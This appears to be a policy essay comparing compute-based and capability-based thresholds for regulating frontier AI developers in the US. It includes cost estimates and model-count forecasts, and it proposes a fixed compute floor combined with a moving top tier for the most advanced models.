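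The ratio is about right for the largest training runs. Grok 4's, the largest with a published estimate, used 50 times the proposed figure, and outsiders suspect there have been larger runs since. But the ratio doesn't hold for all of the most capable models. Anthropic says some of its own used less than ten times the proposed figure.

Sacks is also right that startups will be able to afford runs of this size. At November 2026 rental prices, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $28 million. If hardware keeps improving at its recent pace, the same run will cost about $8 million in three years. If Anthropic had proposed the compute condition alone, the law would soon cover many small companies.

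The size condition addresses most of this objection. A company would have to pay for about 36 such runs in a year to reach the $1 billion spending limit. If it trained a single model at 10^25 FLOP and spent ten times as much again on staff and experiments, it would still be below a third of that limit. Inflation can't push a company over the revenue limit either, since that limit rises with prices. Few developers have large enough models, too. Epoch AI had found only 12 with models above 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025, some of them Chinese. There are surely more now, but the size condition can only reduce the number covered.

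Only the part of the objection about what happens "eventually" still stands. A company with $100 million in AI revenue that grows by 50 percent a year reaches $500 million in about four years, and by then both the revenue and the training run may be unremarkable. Such a company would also feel the costs more than its largest rivals. If compliance cost $20 million a year, that would be 4 percent of $500 million in revenue but only 0.1 percent of $20 billion.

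Another ambiguity is that the framework covers companies that "develop" models requiring more than 10^25 FLOP without specifying whose operations count. Suppose a software company with $600 million in AI revenue takes an open-weight model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and fine-tunes it with another 10^23. If the original training counts, the company is covered, and so is every other software company of that size that adapts a large open model. If only its own compute counts, as in California, it is far below the threshold. Counting the original training could bring in a good part of Silicon Valley, but one sentence in the bill would prevent that. Sacks's objection is therefore a good reason to define the terms carefully and review the dollar amounts, but it does little to support 10^26.

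### Does 10^26 miss powerful models, and who would pay for a lower line?

Anthropic's case rests on two claims. The first is that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP misses some of the most powerful models. For Anthropic's own 2026 models, the only evidence outsiders have is the company's statement. Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, give the claim some independent support. If they are even roughly right, training GPT-5 took less than 10^26 FLOP, so the threshold had already missed one of the world's best models at the time before California enacted it.

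If the company had also trained a larger model, the FRONTIER Act would cover the company but might not cover the smaller model. The Act requires a large developer's safety framework to apply to each of its frontier models, and it defines a critical safety incident by what happens to a frontier model or what one does. A company could be in the highest tier because of one model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and have no duties for a more capable one trained with 8 × 10^25.

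Anthropic also claims that the lower threshold would burden it more than most other developers because it trains more efficiently. If true, this would make its proposal more credible, since companies rarely lobby for rules that hurt them more than their competitors. Testing the claim would require knowing how many models each large company has trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, which no company publishes. In 2025, OpenAI and Google also had models in this range, according to Epoch AI's estimates.

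The claim also depends on which company Anthropic is compared with. Lowering the line from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP would change little for a rival whose important models all exceed 10^26, while Anthropic would have to evaluate and document several more models. But Anthropic has probably trained at least one model above 10^26, so it would already have a framework, auditors and staff. The established company in the table has none of these and would become subject to all the duties for the first time. A lower line would therefore probably burden large companies just behind the leaders most, which makes the proposal less of a sacrifice than Anthropic suggests.

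OpenAI in effect supports 10^26. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) explains that OpenAI published a framework in June under which Congress would write the laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal law and then override the states. All three laws use 10^26. OpenAI doesn't publish its training compute either, so whether that figure favours it is as hard to check as Anthropic's claim.

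### Giving up the fixed figure

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued in August that neither number has a strong technical basis. It said a compute threshold can impose different duties on two models with identical capabilities, for instance because one does much of its computing when answering questions. It wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's body for evaluating AI, to write and update a capability-based definition in consultation with companies.

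CAISI could probably take on this work. The June House draft would establish it in law, give it $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, and task it with evaluating models and tracking progress in AI. The draft would not give it the power to redefine frontier models. Anthropic also expects a capability threshold may become necessary, so it and the Center for Data Innovation disagree more about when to adopt one than about whether to.

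The Center for Data Innovation wants the definition to track dangerous capabilities and to keep the regulated class relatively small, but these goals may conflict. One definition can do both at present because few models have those capabilities. Suppose that in three years 60 models can help someone build a biological weapon. A definition based on that capability would cover all 60. To keep the class small, CAISI would have to raise the standard until it exempted most of them, and the law would then cover only models near the frontier instead of all those with the dangerous capability.

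In June, the AI researcher Joshua Achiam had criticised compute standards, while another researcher, Yo Shavit, had defended them as a protection for smaller models. A small developer planning a run of 10^24 FLOP, for example, knows before it starts that no compute threshold under discussion will apply to it, whereas under a capability definition it would have to wait for test results to find out whether it was covered.

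But a small model that turns out to be dangerous would be just as certain to be exempt. A model like the one from Magic's second training run, which predicted text better than any open base model of its time, would be exempt at both 10^25 and 10^26, regardless of its capabilities. Shavit's argument is strong as long as dangerous capabilities require far more compute than small developers can afford, and it weakens as training becomes more efficient.

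### Selection without a published rule

While Congress debated definitions, the executive branch began reviewing models without publishing its own definition. A few days before the House draft came out, President Trump signed an executive order on voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, Roll Call reported. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), the order called for a framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement.

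Little is known about how officials decide which models belong in the framework. No compute figure or test score for selecting models appears to be public, and The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. The best clues are the models the government is known to have acted on. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, a separate power, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Both cases involved new models from leading companies, so officials seem to select models case by case according to how advanced they are. This is in effect a relative threshold that nobody outside the government can calculate.

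Such a method can cover an efficient model that a compute threshold would miss, and officials can change their criteria overnight. But a developer can't find out in advance whether the government will want to review its model, or afterwards whether a competitor was treated more leniently. Mowshowitz wants the government to be able to stop a dangerous model first and argue about it later, but he thinks the ad hoc action against Claude Fable 5 did lasting damage to relations with American allies. He would prefer a formal mechanism that companies could quickly challenge in court. In its June framework, Anthropic asked for an agency to hold all covered models of equivalent capability to the same standards, with fast judicial review. The agency would then need to measure capability by a method that companies and judges could check.

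## Rules with a fixed floor and a top tier that moves

A law could have two compute thresholds, although people in Washington arguing over 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP assume it would have only one. The developer of any model above a fixed threshold, the floor, would have light duties for as long as anyone used the model: registering it, reporting serious incidents and protecting it against theft. A higher, relative threshold would select the few most advanced models, and their developers would also have to let outsiders test the models at length before release. A model would leave this top tier when newer ones overtook it, but the light duties would still apply because the floor is fixed.

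*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that most risks vary continuously, while a threshold divides developers sharply. Two thresholds fit a gradual increase in risk better than one, and they also suit a regulator with limited staff. Kumar and Manning say governments can cope with the growing number of models either by lightening the duties on less risky ones while hiring more people, or by excluding some models altogether. The combined design takes the first approach, and its moving top tier keeps the most labor-intensive part of the work from growing.

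### Tiers made of fixed figures

Existing laws have tiers but separate them by fixed figures. The EU imposes lighter duties at about 10^23 FLOP and heavier ones at 10^25. Its definition of the upper class moves, but the 10^25 figure has not changed. California separates its two classes of developer by revenue. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would create three classes based on one compute figure, two revenue figures and two spending figures.

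The FRONTIER Act shows how duties could build up across tiers. Under the text published by the U.S. House of Representatives, every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Every three months, large developers must also send the government a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Very large developers must accept continuous assessment by a licensed organisation, which reports at least twice a year. Membership of the top tier depends on how much a developer earns and spends, so it can include a developer that has stopped advancing while excluding a small company with the world's best model.

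### Which duties belong to which line

In 2024 Heim and Koessler divided the models a threshold might cover into three groups. Models above the frontier (10^26 to 10^27 FLOP at the time) matter most because nobody knows what they will be able to do. Models at the frontier (10^25 to 10^26) might already show warning signs, and a government might want to check their developers' safety claims. Covering models below the frontier (10^24 to 10^25) gives a wide margin of safety but is the most likely to burden developers of harmless models.

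The groups have since moved. If the frontier includes all runs within a factor of ten of the largest published one, it now extends from 5 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The EU's threshold marked the bottom of the frontier in 2024 but now lies well inside the group below the frontier. It still carries the duties of a top tier, although it has in effect become a floor.

Heim and Koessler also propose that duties should be lighter and more provisional when the measure that triggers them is cruder, and that stricter duties should have a higher threshold. This favours a low compute floor as long as its duties are light, since including a harmless model then imposes little burden.

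Koessler and colleagues give different roles to three kinds of threshold. Compute thresholds identify models for scrutiny and a few precautions. Capability thresholds determine when a developer must add safeguards or stop. Risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of harm, would for now mainly help to set the capability thresholds, because risk estimates are so unreliable.

Suppose a regulator will let a model raise the yearly chance that someone acquires a biological weapon by at most 1 in 10,000, and expects 20 people a year to try with the model's help. The model may then add at most about 1 in 200,000 to each person's chance of success. If safeguards stop 18 of the 20, the limit for the remaining two rises to about 1 in 20,000. Experts then have to decide which test result corresponds to that limit, and this is the weakest step. Koessler and colleagues want such estimates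 to inform the capability threshold but not determine it.

Each of the three kinds can be fixed or relative. But their division of work suggests that a moving tier is well suited to choosing which models get the most thorough tests. The safeguards can then depend on the results.

### A floor in FLOP or in capability

A legislature could set the floor at 10^25 FLOP of training compute, or at a tested ability such as substantially improving a novice's chance of completing the steps needed to make a biological weapon. Either floor would cover more models over time. A compute floor would cover more as more developers became able to afford the training, whether or not their models were dangerous, while a capability floor would cover only the models that had the dangerous ability.

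The number of models that meet the capability floor may still grow faster. Suppose the ability first appears in a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the largest published run. Suppose also that the largest run then grows fivefold each year, while the compute needed for the ability falls by a factor of three. If every developer uses the latest methods, the simplified version of Kumar and Manning's model gives the following yearly numbers.

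| Years after the ability first appears | New models a year above 10^25 FLOP | New models a year with the ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26 | 0 |
| 1 | 37 | 18 |
| 2 | 48 | 36 |
| 3 | 58 | 54 |
| 4 | 69 | 72 |

At first the compute floor covers many models that lack the ability. After about three and a half years, models below 10^25 FLOP begin to have it, and the floor does not cover them. If the compute needed for the ability falls tenfold a year, this happens after 20 months. A compute floor can therefore stand in for a capability floor only for a limited time.

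The main difficulty with a capability floor is testing. Heim and Koessler warn that it is hard to prove that a model lacks an ability, and that small changes in a question's wording can greatly change the model's answer. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that there are no agreed methods for evaluating even abilities related to cyberattacks and biological weapons.

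*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) examines one capability threshold, for AI that automates AI research. A company reaches it when its best capability score rises at five times a baseline rate. Anthropic's Claude Mythos scored 161 in April 2026, nine points more than Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 61 days earlier. That is about 54 points a year, or 3.3 times the baseline. A comparison over a longer period gives 2.7 times. Mythos was below the threshold on both comparisons, but five more points would have put it above on the shorter one, and the scores came from a chart in a PDF.

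A regulator also has to decide which models to test, and compute is still the easiest way to do that. The most practical floor probably has two parts. Any model above 10^25 FLOP is registered and is given a short set of tests, and any model found to have a listed ability must keep the corresponding safeguards, whatever its size. The second part would cover a small biological model if someone reported it or the regulator had reason to test it.

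### Proposals that come close

No law or bill appears to combine a fixed compute floor with a tier tied to the largest training run, but several proposals have some of the parts. During the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act in 2023, Stanford CRFM (2023), a research centre, suggested a light bottom tier of transparency duties for all foundation models as a compromise between the EU's institutions. A later American model bill, which Mowshowitz describes in *RTFB*, had four levels of concern. Developers of medium-concern systems would have checked them every month for new capabilities, and high-concern systems would have needed permits. Because post-training can move a model up a tier, monthly checks can catch changes that a single test before release would miss.

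OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), the June plan to turn the state laws into a federal one, comes closest to this structure in outline. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* reports that the plan adds a mandatory evaluation by CAISI of "the most capable frontier models". If that phrase means the leading models at any given time, the plan has a moving top tier above a fixed floor of 10^26 FLOP. The Institute for Security and Technology criticises the plan for letting CAISI develop tests that don't yet exist together with the companies whose models CAISI would evaluate.

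*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends different depths of audit. All frontier developers would have the lightest, which relies heavily on information from the company and mostly examines particular systems. The companies closest to the state of the art should soon have a deeper audit, in which auditors see more confidential material and examine the company as a whole. Both thresholds move, because the proposal counts a model as frontier AI only while it is no more than a year behind the best model. The proposal therefore has no fixed floor, and an older model eventually goes unaudited unless its developer still makes newer ones.

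The framework Anthropic published in June includes a relative duty. Developers that meet its size test and train models above 10^25 FLOP would publish a risk report every six months on the models they offer. They would publish a separate report on a new model only if it was materially more capable in a listed risk area than any covered model they had released before, or had materially weaker safeguards than a comparable one. Because each new model is compared with the company's own earlier models, the company needs no information about its rivals, and their progress does not loosen its duty to report. The disadvantage is that a developer two years behind the leaders would still have to write a full report each time it materially improved on its previous best.

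### One rule from 2026 to 2028

A rule of this kind could set a floor at 10^25 FLOP and a top tier for models within half an order of magnitude of the largest training run to date. The top tier would then begin at the compute used in that run divided by 3.2. Kumar and Manning's forecasts give the number of models in each tier, with 90 percent intervals in brackets.

| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
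| All models above the floor at the end of the year | 77 (51 to 119) | 117 (76 to 201) | 165 (103 to 306) |
| New models above the floor, from the medians | 32 | 40 | 48 |
| New models in the top tier | 7 (2 to 16) | 8 (3 to 15) | 8 (3 to 17) |

Of 120 new models over three years, 23 enter the top tier. If the heavy duties cost $20 million per model and the light ones $1 million, developers pay about $560 million in total, compared with $2.4 billion if the heavy duties applied to all 120. The saving depends on keeping the floor duties light, because the number of registered models more than doubles between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028.

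The top tier could be smaller or larger than the forecast. Between 2020 and 2023, only three to five notable models a year were this close to the largest. Kumar and Manning's median for 2024 is 16, because they set that year's largest model at GPT-4o's 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, less than Gemini Ultra had used the year before. When the largest training runs stop growing, more developers catch up and the tier grows. A tier defined as models within a year of the best would instead shrink if capability scores stopped rising. A model would then have to match today's best score to qualify, and *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that very few systems would.

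A hypothetical model is trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and released in October 2026. The regulator updates the upper threshold every three months, the interval in Kumar and Manning's example. The largest training run is 5 × 10^26 FLOP until January 2027 and then grows fivefold a year.

| Date | Largest run (FLOP) | Top tier begins at | Status of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | 5 × 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^26 | Top tier |
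| January 2027 | 5 × 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^26 | Top tier |
| April 2027 | 7.5 × 10^26 | 2.4 × 10^26 | Top tier |
| July 2027 | 1.1 × 10^27 | 3.5 × 10^26 | Floor only |
| December 2028 | about 1.2 × 10^28 | about 3.7 × 10^27 | Floor only |

The model spends nine months in the top tier, or twelve if the compute of the largest run grows only 2.5-fold a year. At the end of 2028, its training compute is about a fortieth of the largest run's but 30 times the floor, so its developer must still protect it and report incidents.

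A model that could help someone make a biological weapon in 2026 will still be able to in July 2027. Leaving the top tier should therefore end only the duties meant to discover what a model can do, such as repeated outside testing. Safeguards against an ability that testers have found should stay until evidence shows they are no longer needed. Otherwise, a model could lose its safeguards while it is still dangerous, which is the main weakness of a purely relative rule.

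Because models stay in the top tier only briefly, some duties make little sense there. The FRONTIER Act gives developers 90 days to comply after they enter a higher class. With fivefold growth and continuous updates, even a model that matches the largest training run stays in this top tier for less than nine months, and about a third of models would leave within 90 days. An annual audit of each model would often begin too late. Pre-release tests suit a moving tier much better. Audits of security and management could instead depend on the company, as a Carnegie Endowment (2025) paper suggests in favouring regulation of large developers over individual models.

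The compute-based tier would still miss some of the best models. A leading Claude model trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP is below the upper threshold in every row of the table. The floor makes this mistake less serious, since the model has to take the short tests anyway. If it scored as high as top-tier models, the regulator could move it up. Under a purely relative rule, the developer would have no reason to contact the regulator.

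### Complexity, certainty and cost

Two thresholds are more complicated than one, but this rule needs only two numbers, 10^25 and 3.2, while the FRONTIER Act needs five. Most of the extra work is in measuring the largest run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that existing compute rules rely on developers' self-reported figures. An error in those figures would put a model in the wrong tier, but the basic duties would still apply to a model that had clearly used more than 10^25 FLOP.

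Developers are still unsure of their future status under the top tier, but the law could remove this uncertainty by applying the upper threshold in force on the day training starts. Developers would then know their duties in advance, and delaying a release wouldn't change them. However, the tier would include some models that were behind the frontier by the time they were released.

Two thresholds also give developers two lines to stay under, but developers save less by staying under each one. If the floor duties cost $1 million, few companies would weaken a model that costs $28 million to train just to escape them. A developer that stays under the upper threshold saves only the difference in cost between the heavy and light duties. If legislators gradually add expensive duties to the floor, developers will have more reason to stay below it.

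Testing is the most likely of these, and it costs money. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that small startups unable to afford even a light audit might not launch their products. It also estimates that specialised organisations and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety evaluations at the start of 2026. If a regulator demanded deep tests of all 48 new models in 2028, many of the tests would probably be superficial.

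If developers choose and pay their own testers, the testers have a reason to be lenient. The FRONTIER Act lets large developers pay their auditors but forbids making the payment depend on the result. Anthropic suggests a common industry fund and, in high-stakes cases, random assignment of highly rated evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists insurers, large customers and an industry levy as other funding sources, but recommends none of them yet because there is little evidence on how well they work.

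A levy looks affordable. If a short set of tests costs $500,000, testing the 40 new models that are above the floor but below the top tier in 2028 would cost $20 million. Split among the eight models in the top tier, that is $2.5 million each, or about 0.6 percent of the cost of training the smallest model now in that tier at November 2026 rental prices. But charging only the top tier would give developers one more reason to stay out of it. Charging every registered model in proportion to its training compute would avoid a sudden jump in the levy at the top tier's threshold, and the largest developers would still pay most of the total.
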